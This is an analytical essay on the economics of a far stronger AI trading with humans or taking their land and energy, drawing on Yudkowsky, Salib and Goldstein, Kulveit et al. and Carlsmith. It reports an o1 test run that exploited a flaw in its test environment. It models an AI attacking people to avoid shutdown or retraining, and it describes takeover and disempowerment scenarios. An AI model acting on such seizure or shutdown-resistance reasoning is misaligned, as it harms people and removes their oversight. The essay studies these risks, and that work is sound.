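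Crettez (2022), in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, proposes compensating the losers from free trade so that everyone can still afford what they chose before. People receive the extra cost of what they used to buy and hand over the extra income from what they used to sell. In the grain market, if the price with these transfers in place were 6 coins, a rise of 3, each villager would receive 4 × 3 = 12 coins and the farmer would pay 12 × 3 = 36, so the transfers would balance. A villager could then keep buying 4 sacks, or buy 2 and have 12 coins left for something else. The newcomer would get grain only if some villagers preferred the coins or the farmer had more to sell.

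This remedy protects the villagers' old choices without banning the newcomer, but it requires a government that can make the farmer pay. If the person who gained were stronger than the government, the villagers would have to rely on that person's goodwill.

### What has to be true for both sides to gain

The weak agent gained from trade because the strong one bought its food instead of taking it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example of why secure holdings matter. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, the person uses half the energy needed to make the hamburgers, and the AI uses 10 joules instead of the 20 needed to make the video. But the AI might do far better by seizing the person's energy supply, so the trade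 is safe only if something already protects that supply.

Both sides must also be free to refuse. A robber who offers you your life for your wallet proposes an exchange you both prefer to the alternative, but only because he created that alternative. The weak agent can reject a bad price because it can make a tool itself. It would lose that protection if it sold its workshop or forgot how to make tools.

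Trade can also harm outsiders. If the strong agent's forge poisons a stream, people downstream may lose more than the two traders gain, and the traders' prices won't reflect that loss. A strict rule against harming outsiders would also forbid the newcomer to buy grain, since this could raise the price for others, and hardly any market could satisfy such a rule. A more practical rule would prevent or charge for damage like the poisoned stream, and limit or compensate serious losses from price changes.

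Finally, the weak agent must have something the strong agent wants enough to bother trading for. A commenter on *Will we ever run out of new jobs* points out that if AI systems are far better than people at everything, arranging a trade could take more resources than the trade saves. When the strong agent makes 10 tools a day, saving 0.67 of a tool saves it 1.6 hours. If it made 10,000 tools a day, the same trade would save it less than six seconds, so even a minute of negotiating would take more time than the trade saved.

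Bundling jobs can have a similar effect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that a firm may do best to give an AI system a step that a person could do more cheaply, because having the AI do that step along with the ones before or after it can cost less than bringing in a person for that step alone. The usual explanation of *comparative advantage* leaves this out because it considers one job at a time.

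Even when trade takes place, the weaker side may not earn enough to live on. Econlib describes a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages move towards the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a worker's skills. If $5 of computing could do a day of someone's work, employers would have little reason to pay her much more than $5, whatever her comparative advantage. She could be better off than with no job and still be unable to pay her rent. The weak agent in the first example avoids this because it has its own land and can always make 2 units of food.

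Some human skills may hold their value longer than others. In a simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), wages fall as AI systems improve, both for people who are good at producing things and for people who are good at coordinating. The producers leave employment, while the coordinators move into teams of AI workers and still earn more than they could elsewhere.

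## When a stronger agent gains more by taking than by trading

In the food-and-tools example, the strong agent gained 0.67 of a tool a day by trading with the weak one. The example left out the weak agent's land. Suppose the strong agent could make 5 extra tools a day if it had that land, and the weak agent can't produce anything without it. Taking the land would end the trade, but the strong agent would still come out ahead whenever

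5 − cost of seizure > 0.67

The stronger agent gains more by taking the land than by trading whenever seizing and holding it costs less than 4.33 tools a day. That cost includes fighting, guarding the land afterwards, whatever the fighting destroys, and any punishment by others.

The weak agent can't make trading more attractive than taking by offering a better price. The worst price it would accept is 2 units of food per tool, and at that price the strong agent gains one tool a day. Even if the weak agent gave away all its food, the strong agent would save only the time needed to make 2 tools.

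The weak agent could rent out the land instead. A rent of 3 tools a day would give it more than the 1.33 tools it could get by selling food, and the strong agent would keep the other 2. But the strong agent won't pay more in rent than seizure would cost. If seizure costs half a tool a day, the weak agent can get at most half a tool a day in rent. Both agents prefer this agreement to a fight, but it leaves the weak agent worse off than before they met, when it could make a whole tool a day.

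*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models the possibility that, between humans and AI, the stronger side gains more by taking than by trading. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. For the weaker side, that may be much less than it had before it had anyone to bargain with.

Seizure can become more attractive over a longer period. If taking the land uses up 1,000 tools once and nothing afterwards, it leaves the strong agent worse off than trading would for the first 230 days and better off after that.

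### A gap in the solar panels

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would not spare Earth just because doing so meant giving up little energy. He is responding to people who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous, who sometimes point out that the solar system is large enough that such an AI could leave Earth alone. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for us. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault would hardly miss but still wouldn't send.

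If people tried to buy their sunlight from the AI, it would be like trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. He might value the cookie at more than $77, but he can get one for less elsewhere. To pay for the sunlight, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than what it could make from the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Comparative advantage doesn't show that a stronger country gains more by trading for its neighbour's work than by taking its neighbour's land. Europeans in the Americas could have traded with the people there, but they often took the land instead.

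The argument assumes that at least one AI would want all the light. Yudkowsky's main reason is commercial. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its maker would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the computer and had it print the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, which is very different from wanting all of a star's light. The commercial argument is better, because one AI that wanted all the light would be enough, however many others wanted only a little.

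Yudkowsky also points out that comparative advantage didn't save horses when cars arrived. According to Mohseni, the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. One reply is that horses never traded with anyone. They didn't own themselves or their fields, and they couldn't refuse work or earn wages to spend. People own their labour, and many also own land, houses or shares, so they could live on rent and dividends even if nobody wanted to hire them. This difference protects people only if someone enforces their ownership against the AI.

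Another reply is that the AI would gain almost nothing by taking our sunlight, so even slight concern for people might stop it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued along these lines. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about us could keep us alive using little energy, since all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But he denies that anyone knows how to make an AI care.

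Mohseni works out how much concern would be needed from an AI that no longer depended on people. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to human welfare, with the rest of the weight on its own goal. Leaving people the resources they need costs its goal an amount C and gives people a benefit B. The AI will do so only if

α × B ≥ (1 − α) × C, which means α ≥ C / (C + B)

If B is 1 and C is 0.001, a weight of 0.1% is enough. If C is 1, the AI has to care about people as much as about its own goal, and if C is 1,000, it has to care about almost nothing but people. So slight concern is enough only if the AI has little use for the resources that people need. This might be true of an AI that judged its success by the fraction of the Sun's energy it controlled. It would not be true of an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, because better technology would let it make more paperclips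 from the same light, and C would keep growing. Mohseni adds that the weights depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, and that α could stay well below 1 if people also learned to live well on less.

So the size of Earth's share doesn't settle the dispute, because it would matter a great deal to an AI with a nearly satisfied goal and some concern for people, but not at all to one with an insatiable goal and no concern for them.

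### Fighting, taxing and paying

Economists who study conflict let people choose between making things and taking them.

Jack Hirshleifer found that the poorer side in a conflict often ends up closer in wealth to the richer one than it started, which he called the *paradox of power*. Suppose two sides have 10 and 5 units of effort to divide between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, and each side's share equals its share of the total fighting effort. Each does best to spend 3.75 units on fighting. That leaves 7.5 units in the pot, and each side gets half. The poorer side spends a larger fraction of its effort on fighting because it has less production to lose and can win some of its richer opponent's output.

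| Effort available (strong, weak) | Effort spent on fighting | Final income |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5 | 3.75, 3.75 | 3.75, 3.75 |
| 10, 2 | 2.9, 2 | 4.2, 2.9 |
| 10, 2, if the larger force has a much bigger advantage | 3.3, 2 | 5.9, 0.8 |

In the middle row, the weak side ends up with more than the 2 units it could have produced in peace. The last row assumes that shares depend on the fourth power of fighting effort, so a somewhat larger force takes nearly everything and the paradox disappears. Hirshleifer likewise found that the paradox holds only when fighting isn't too decisive.

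Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1992 that two sides without property rights may still live in peace, even if they meet only once. Neither side arms if weapons aren't very effective and both contribute similar amounts to production. If their contributions differ greatly, the less productive side may arm alone and take a larger share, which amounts to tribute. It has more power because it gives up less by making weapons. If weapons are effective enough, both sides arm.

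These results are less reassuring about AI than they look. The strong side's advantage in both models is in production, while a very capable AI might be better at fighting too. Both models also assume that the two sides fight only over what they produce, so the strong agent can't take the weak agent's original resources, such as land.

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) drop that protection. In their jungle, nobody owns anything. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger agent can take whatever a weaker one has without losing any resources. The strongest agent takes the goods it likes best, the next strongest chooses from what is left, and so on. Nobody needs to fight, because a weaker agent that knows it would lose can hand its goods over.

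Under standard assumptions, the result is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing, but an efficient outcome can still leave the weakest agent with nothing. Economists often praise markets for being efficient, and Rubinstein says one of his aims was to expose the rhetoric in that praise.

Weak agents in the jungle get anything only because every agent has a limited capacity to consume. A strong agent that could use only eight of ten fields would take the best eight and leave two. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without such limits the strongest agent would take everything, and Yudkowsky's AI corresponds to an agent with no such limit.

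A strong agent may also want something that the weak have not yet produced. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc, which people own and produce. It trades if people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than they would lose to the theft. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so the AI takes a little and lets them keep the rest.

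If people have nowhere to go, a patient AI still does better to tax them than to strip them bare. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first period, s what it can take in each later period from people who have stopped making much, and T what it can collect in tax every period. With a discount factor of δ, it prefers to tax if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the stronger agent taxes when δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that building AI systems to care only about the short term could make them more predatory. Even an AI with just one chance to steal might pay in advance, because people could refuse to produce more than they need for themselves until it paid.

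The formula gives a different answer for land. Taken land yields 5 tools today and 5 tools every day afterwards, so S and s are equal and the left side is zero. A tax of 2 tools a day is therefore never better than taking the land, however patient the AI is. In Thompson's model, people are safer if the AI needs them to keep working to get what it wants. They lose that safety if the AI can mine the zinc itself or wants the land they live on.

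### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law so that peaceful trade becomes the better choice for both people and AI systems. They focus on systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. Current law treats such a system as property, so its owner may delete it or retrain it with new goals, and the courts and police would support the owner. The system therefore has a reason to attack people before they shut it down, and people have a reason to shut it down first.

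The payoffs are invented, but they show the structure. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking gets each side 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

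Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted might help a little. People would still make them work but would treat them better, so an AI that obeyed might get 1,500 and people 3,500. Obeying would then be better for the AI than a war worth 1,000. But this solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI from attacking, and would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. People might also withdraw the right as soon as it became burdensome.

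Salib and Goldstein prefer the rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since the winner would leave no court in which to sue, but a court can enforce a sale of computing time. If each sale is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 sales are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack:

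| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | Over 5,000, over 5,000 |

Each side now does best to trade if the other trades, but attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so each also needs reason to believe that the other will keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein think the law could provide that reason, because granting these rights would show that people meant to trade.

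The figure of 1,667 is correct only if future sales count as much as present ones. If the future is discounted, more sales are generally needed, as Salib and Goldstein write, but with a heavy enough discount no number of sales would be enough. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of sales is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. A risk greater than 1 in 1,667 that each sale will be the last would therefore make attack more profitable, however long the sales might otherwise have continued.

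The tables also treat an attack as a one-time gain, but in the land example the attacker gains 5 tools a day for as long as the land lasts, compared with 0.67 from trade. Repeating the game makes peace more attractive only if trade yields more per day than the seized land would, so in this example it makes peace less attractive. The proposal is therefore less convincing for an AI that mainly wants people's land or energy than for one that needs their continuing cooperation.

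War destroys resources, which gives both sides a reason to settle. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side expects to end up with 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both would do better under any settlement that gives each of them more than that. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning, it would expect 76% from fighting and people would expect 4%. Both sides could still do better by settling, but the settlements they would both prefer to war would leave people with only between 4% and 24%.

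They also cite studies of trade and peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade can reduce conflict between groups of people. It is weaker evidence about a party that could replace the other's labour, since neither group in these studies could do that.

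Mohseni makes this objection precise. Suppose an AI could produce 90% as much without people as with them. If it doesn't care about them, it will give them at most 10% of the resources for their help. If they need 15% to live as well as they did before AI, they can't get it through any trade the AI would accept. If people could also do damage worth 8% of the AI's potential output when talks failed, it might give them up to 18% to avoid conflict, though it would then be better off if they didn't exist. Mohseni expects both the value of people's help and the damage they could do to fall as AI improves, but this is an assumption of the model, and AI might keep creating new tasks for which it needs people.

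Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails for an AI that could win a war with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. They argue that such an AI would have to be very powerful, and that in most cases where the rights make any difference, they reduce the danger. The exception is an AI that uses its earnings to become too powerful for people to fight. If people foresaw this, they might attack while they still had a chance, and they would find it hard to believe an AI's promise to behave later. Salib and Goldstein therefore would not give AI systems rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private.

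Other critics worry that AI rights would do harm even without a war. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too*, fears that companies with no humans behind them could become the most successful in the world and lobby politicians. Denying these companies the vote wouldn't stop them from lobbying, which takes only money. Some experts also fear that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already limits people's rights when they conflict with the rights of others, and that a shutdown procedure with due process would be at least as safe and practical for AI systems with rights as for those without. Neither a court order nor an owner's order is much use against a system that can ignore it.

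### Wages, rent and who owns the land

Salib and Goldstein think an AI that was better than humans at every task might still pay for human labour, depending on which resource it was short of. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to maintain its computers and save its own processing for mathematics, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, each worker uses energy the AI needs, and its best plan may be to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

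Economic models of wages usually assume that nobody seizes anyone else's property. In Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model, AI eventually does all the work that would otherwise hold back growth, though people may keep some less essential jobs. Wages approach the cost of the computing that could replace a worker. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

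Total wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If national income rose from 100 to 10,000 while labour's share fell from 60% to 1%, total wages would rise from 60 to 100. Restrepo's model assumes that computing power has secure owners and that growth depends on adding more of it, so scarce land doesn't limit the economy.

Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive if the number of AI workers grew much faster than the other things workers need to do their work, such as land. Suppose output depends on labour and a fixed amount of land, and landowners receive a third of it. If AI workers that can do any human job make the workforce 1,000 times larger, output rises a hundredfold, but each worker's wage falls to a tenth of what it was unless better technology makes up the difference. At that wage, a family with only its labour to sell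 could no longer feed itself. Rents rise a hundredfold along with output, so a family that owned a field could become rich without working.

People who own something that AI needs may still gain nothing by trading it. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups of people can supply it, they will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A single group that controlled all the advanced chips could charge far more, but the rest of humanity would benefit only if that group chose to share.

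In these models, property is therefore most people's best protection. Rents and dividends from what they own could support them, as could taxes on those who own more. The economist Robin Hanson, whose view Mohseni describes, argues that people could live on what they own, as pensioners do, if AI systems and people accepted the same laws. This isn't far-fetched, since courts have protected many owners who were too old or ill to defend themselves, but those courts relied on police who were stronger than any thief. If AI systems take over policing, owners' safety will depend on the systems' goals and on who can stop them.

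Cheap AI labour would also change the strong agent's original comparison between trading and taking. In the example of the enlarged workforce, a day of human work loses nine tenths of its value while a field becomes worth 100 times as much. An AI would therefore gain less than before by trading with the field's owner and more by taking the field.

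## How mutually beneficial trade can create control

If a field's owner has come to rely on trading with a stronger agent, that agent may be able to get what it wants from the owner by threatening to stop trading, without taking the field. This can happen even when both sides entered the trade freely and both still gain from it.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a relation between people, as Bachrach and Baratz did. His principle is

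Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B depends more on A the more B wants what A can grant or withhold, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere, allowing for the drawbacks of the alternatives. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. When the settlers' well ran dry, they wanted water as much as before but had lost their alternative to the hermit's pump, so her power over them grew.

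Emerson's own example is of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now needs B less, while B still needs A just as much. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, perhaps without any of the three understanding why.

Emerson argued that two people who depend heavily on each other can each have far more control over the other than casual friends have. He therefore disagreed with Hobbes, who reasoned that equal powers cancel out. Emerson called the difference between the two people's dependence the *power advantage*, and it determines whether one side dominates.

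The weaker side's values may also change in a way that makes the stronger side's demands less painful, which Emerson called *cost reduction*. This resembles the kind of power Lukes described. It doesn't change the imbalance of power, so someone who has stopped minding one demand is still vulnerable to the next.

### When a skill lapses

Suppose a strong agent and a weak one can make 20 units a day by working together. Alone, the strong agent makes 10 and the weak one 4. These are their *outside options*, what each gets if the deal fails. Working together adds 20 − 14 = 6 units, and if they split those 6 equally, the strong agent gets 13 and the weak one 7.

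After a few years of doing only its part of the joint work, the weak agent has forgotten how to do the rest, and alone it could make only 1 unit. Working together now adds 20 − 11 = 9 units. The weak agent gets half of that plus the 1 unit it could make alone, or 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 units.

| | Skills kept | Skills lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent alone | 4 | 1 |
| Weak agent with the deal | 7 | 5.5 |
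| Strong agent with the deal | 13 | 14.5 |
| Weak agent's loss if the deal ends | 3 | 4.5 |

The weak agent is still 1.5 units better off than before it had a partner. But it would now lose 4.5 units instead of 3 if it were cut off, and the strong agent has gained 1.5 units a day just because its partner forgot something.

The strong agent would also lose 4.5 units if the deal ended, since the two split the gains equally. But that is 31% of the strong agent's income and 82% of the weak one's. The strong agent could live on its remaining 10 units indefinitely, whereas the weak one might not last a month on 1. The strong agent's threat to walk away is therefore more believable.

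Suppose the strong agent uses this advantage to demand another 4 units a day. Agreeing would leave the weak agent with 1.5 and refusing would leave it with 1, so it would still do better to agree. It would then be worse off than before the two met, when it made 4. No such demand could have pushed it below 4 while it kept its skills. Even if the strong agent never makes the demand, the weak agent is exposed to it, which is domination in Pettit's sense.

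### A large country and a small one

The economist Albert Hirschman described the same danger between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Suppose the trade between two countries makes up half of the small one's total trade and 1% of the large one's. If it stopped, the large country could soon find other buyers and sellers, but the small one would have to reorganise much of its economy. To avoid this, its government might agree to join an alliance or drop a complaint. Hirschman also considered which goods were traded. As the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) explains, cutting off a country's supply of crude oil usually hurts it much more than cutting off its supply of textiles, because oil is more essential and harder to replace.

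*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country whose power comes from the gap between what others get by accepting its demands and what they get by refusing. The country can widen this gap by damaging their alternatives or by offering them a better deal. For example, a bank benefits more from an international payment system when more banks use it, so all banks gain by joining the largest one. The smaller systems then become poor substitutes, and the country that controls the largest can threaten to shut others out.

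Governments use such dependence. China kept out Norwegian salmon for nearly a decade after the dissident Liu Xiaobo received the Nobel Peace Prize, and it blocked exports of some rare earth minerals to Japan after the arrest of a Chinese fishing captain. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) found in twenty years of trade data that two governments negotiated more when one became more able to hurt the other by disrupting trade. They also found that countries adjusted their trade to build up this kind of power when relations worsened. More negotiation doesn't show that the dependent country made concessions, so the study is better evidence that governments notice dependence than that they benefit from it.

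The evidence for Hirschman's main historical example has also weakened. He thought Nazi Germany had used trade to exploit the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, examined German foreign exchange records for 1938 to 1940 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. The region had come to depend on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. As with the settlers' dry well, the stronger party needn't have planned this loss of alternatives.

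Hirschman later criticised the book himself. In *Beyond asymmetry*, he argued that a small country often works harder to escape its dependence than the large one works to preserve it, because the relationship matters much more to the small country and the large country's ministers may rarely think about it.

### When a partner's larger gain matters

If trade can shift power, a country might refuse a deal that makes it richer because the deal makes its partner richer still. Political scientists argued about this in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Joseph Grieco held that states worry about gaps as well as about their own gains, and wrote a state's satisfaction as

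U = V − k × (W − V)

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how much it minds the gap. In the bargaining example, the strong agent starts 6 units ahead, and the original deal keeps the gap at 6, so the weak agent should accept it whatever k is. Once its skills have lapsed, the gap is 9. The weak agent has then gained 1.5 units and fallen 3 further behind, so by Grieco's formula it should regret the deal if k is above 0.5.

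Robert Powell thought that this misidentified the reason for the worry. In his model, states care only about their own payoffs, but a partner that gains more today may be able to use its advantage to attack tomorrow. States therefore have to consider the difference in gains when war would do the attacker little enough harm to be tempting, but they can ignore it and cooperate when war would be too harmful to start. Duncan Snidal added that the problem shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. With only two states, one that cared only about the difference in gains would treat every deal as a contest, but among twenty, a state that refuses good deals falls behind all those that accept them.

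Powell's account seems the most useful because it explains why the same gap can be harmless in one case and dangerous in another. Suppose a deal raises the weak agent's income from 7 to 8 and the strong agent's from 13 to 40. The gap does the weak agent little harm if the strong agent spends the extra income on music and the weak agent keeps its skills and has courts to protect its land. But if the strong agent buys weapons, or buys up everyone else who might trade with the weak agent, the weak agent may wish it had refused the deal.

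The side that expects to fall behind may also act early. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model two countries whose trade shifts power so much that one is tempted to start a trade war before the shift is complete. Moderate trade barriers can then keep the peace by reducing what a country expects to gain from such a war, but the countries give up some wealth.

### Institutions that stop needing people

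*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could end up in the weak agent's position without any AI system planning it. People deliberately influence large institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they depend on them. Shops sell coffee to people who have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to labour.

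By Emerson's principle, the people's power over their government equals the government's dependence on them. Suppose a government raises 100 units of tax a year, 60 of them from wages. A general strike would threaten 60% of its revenue. If AI-run industry later raises the government's revenue to 1,000 units, with only 10 from wages, the same strike would threaten 1%.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to bring this about. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, since AI systems can work around the clock and are easy to copy. People also have less reason to learn a job that they expect AI to do soon, so their skills may start to decline before AI can replace them. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments. Arendt saw that a ruler is restrained by the need for supporters, and automating the work of soldiers, police and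 officials would remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which get their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to citizens because they don't need their taxes.

Culture has also depended on people. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems produce and pass on much of the world's culture, harmful beliefs could keep spreading even after ruining the people who held them.

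In response, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This could keep people fed, but it would also make them more dependent on the state just as the state was becoming less dependent on them. The companies could also spend part of their profits lobbying against the tax.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of what happens. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal in the states they live in even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is easier to believe, since it requires only that AI do most of the work. Absolute disempowerment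 also requires that people fail to keep enough property, votes or public support to meet their needs.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. They include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that might slow the slide. People act on expectations as well as events, as depositors do in a bank run. People who expected AI to make them powerless might organise against it long before it could, and the resulting conflict might change which AI systems people built.

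This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and expect those who hold out against automation to lose to those who don't. Success also depends heavily on timing, since a strike against automation could be very effective while employers still need the strikers and nearly useless ten years later.

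It is also unclear how far governments serve people only because they need them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the dependence on citizens that helped create them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote. These cases are encouraging, but there is no example yet of how a state treats people when it needs almost none of them. Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and police, and pensioners have children who work.

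Obedient AI systems might help by following politics and bargaining on people's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their proposals, but warn that even if each system follows its instructions, together they can still produce a result nobody wanted. For instance, every firm might save money by replacing its workers, until few people could afford what the firms sold.

There is little direct evidence of gradual disempowerment from 2026. Jedlička relies on theory and historical analogy. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Claude conversations examined individual users, not whether employers or governments needed people less. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, as well as the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. Without several years of such figures, gradual disempowerment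 remains a forecast based on incentives.

### What protection costs

Emerson's principle implies that the weaker side can regain balance by wanting less of what the stronger side provides or by finding it elsewhere. It can also make the stronger side value the relationship more, or join with others so that the stronger side has nobody else to turn to. The European Union could use this last method. The Harvard Gazette reports that, by Liu and Yang's measure, China has power over each member separately, but the Union would have power over China if its members acted as one country.

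A weak agent can gain a lot from finding another supplier. Suppose a second strong agent offers it the same partnership. Each strong agent makes 10 units alone, so each could give the weak agent up to 10 of the 20 they would make together without being worse off. If the strong agents compete for the partnership, the weak agent's income could rise from 5.5 to nearly 10, even though it has not regained its skills.

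The drawback is that several small suppliers may be less efficient than one large one. Clayton and colleagues show that countries which each protect themselves separately can go too far. In their simplest model, every country abandons the dominant payment system for its own, and all are worse off than if nobody had used coercion or guarded against it. But a little diversification may be enough. A supplier that controls 95% of an essential input has far more power than one that controls 85%, because the extra 10% gives a medium-sized country an alternative source. Clayton and colleagues therefore estimate that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key inputs. Competition between AI companies could protect their customers in this way, but it would protect workers less, since all the companies might be selling systems that replace the same workers.

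Keeping up old skills takes time. If the weak agent spends 1 unit a day on practice, it ends up with 6 units instead of the 5.5 it would get after its skills lapsed. Practice would be worthwhile as long as it took less than 1.5 units a day, and could take more if the agent feared being cut off. But the two agents together now have 19 units to live on instead of 20. A hospital whose doctors regularly made diagnoses without AI would also get less done, and might lose patients to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that the more value a human oversight rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. If only some countries adopt such rules, the richest economies may be the ones where people have least influence.

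Reserves give the weak agent time to recover if it is cut off from trade. Suppose it would need 60 days to relearn its old skills and would make 1 unit a day in the meantime. To live on 4 units a day, it would need 60 × 3 = 180 units in store. If it saves everything above 4 from its daily income of 5.5, it fills the store in 120 days, during which it consumes no more than it did before it traded. The store protects it only if it can still relearn those skills. A country that had closed its medical schools would need much more than two months' supplies.

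The strong agent can also bind itself not to exploit the weak one's dependence. It gives up the extra 4 units a day it might have demanded, but it may still be better off, because if the weak agent foresaw that demand and refused to trade, the strong one would make 10 units instead of 13. Clayton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about dominant countries. These countries can preserve their power by accepting international rules that limit its use, because other countries then have less reason to avoid dealing with them.

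Such a promise gives little protection unless the strong agent would lose something by breaking it. While the weak agent can still leave, it can punish a broken promise by leaving. Once it can't, someone else has to enforce the promise, and they must be both strong enough to do so and willing to protect an agent that may have nothing to offer in return.

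## From wanting options to seeking power over humanity

An agent with nothing left to offer may still be safe if the strong agent doesn't want its land and has no reason to fear it. According to a well-known argument about AI, people couldn't count on either. The argument has four steps:

1. More options are useful for many different goals.
2. Capable AI systems will therefore seek more options.
3. Seeking options means gaining control over people or over what they need.
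4. Humanity will therefore lose power.

The first two steps are about power-to, while the last is about what people will still be able to do and how much say they will have. The argument works only if the third step connects the first two to the last.

### Bostrom's and Carlsmith's versions

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence covers the first two steps, but he is more cautious about the rest. He concludes only that we can't assume his pi-calculating superintelligence would avoid harming human interests. It might even promote human welfare as long as that was the best way to get more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. The danger he describes therefore depends on the AI's situation, and he adds that rival superintelligences could change an agent's reasons in ways nobody fully understands.

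Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises, each of which takes the earlier ones for granted. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or strategy. These systems will make and carry out plans, and will understand what they could gain from power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
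3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

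Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% in May 2022. He focuses on power-seeking because other failures are easier to contain. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread. An AI system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist attempts to stop it.

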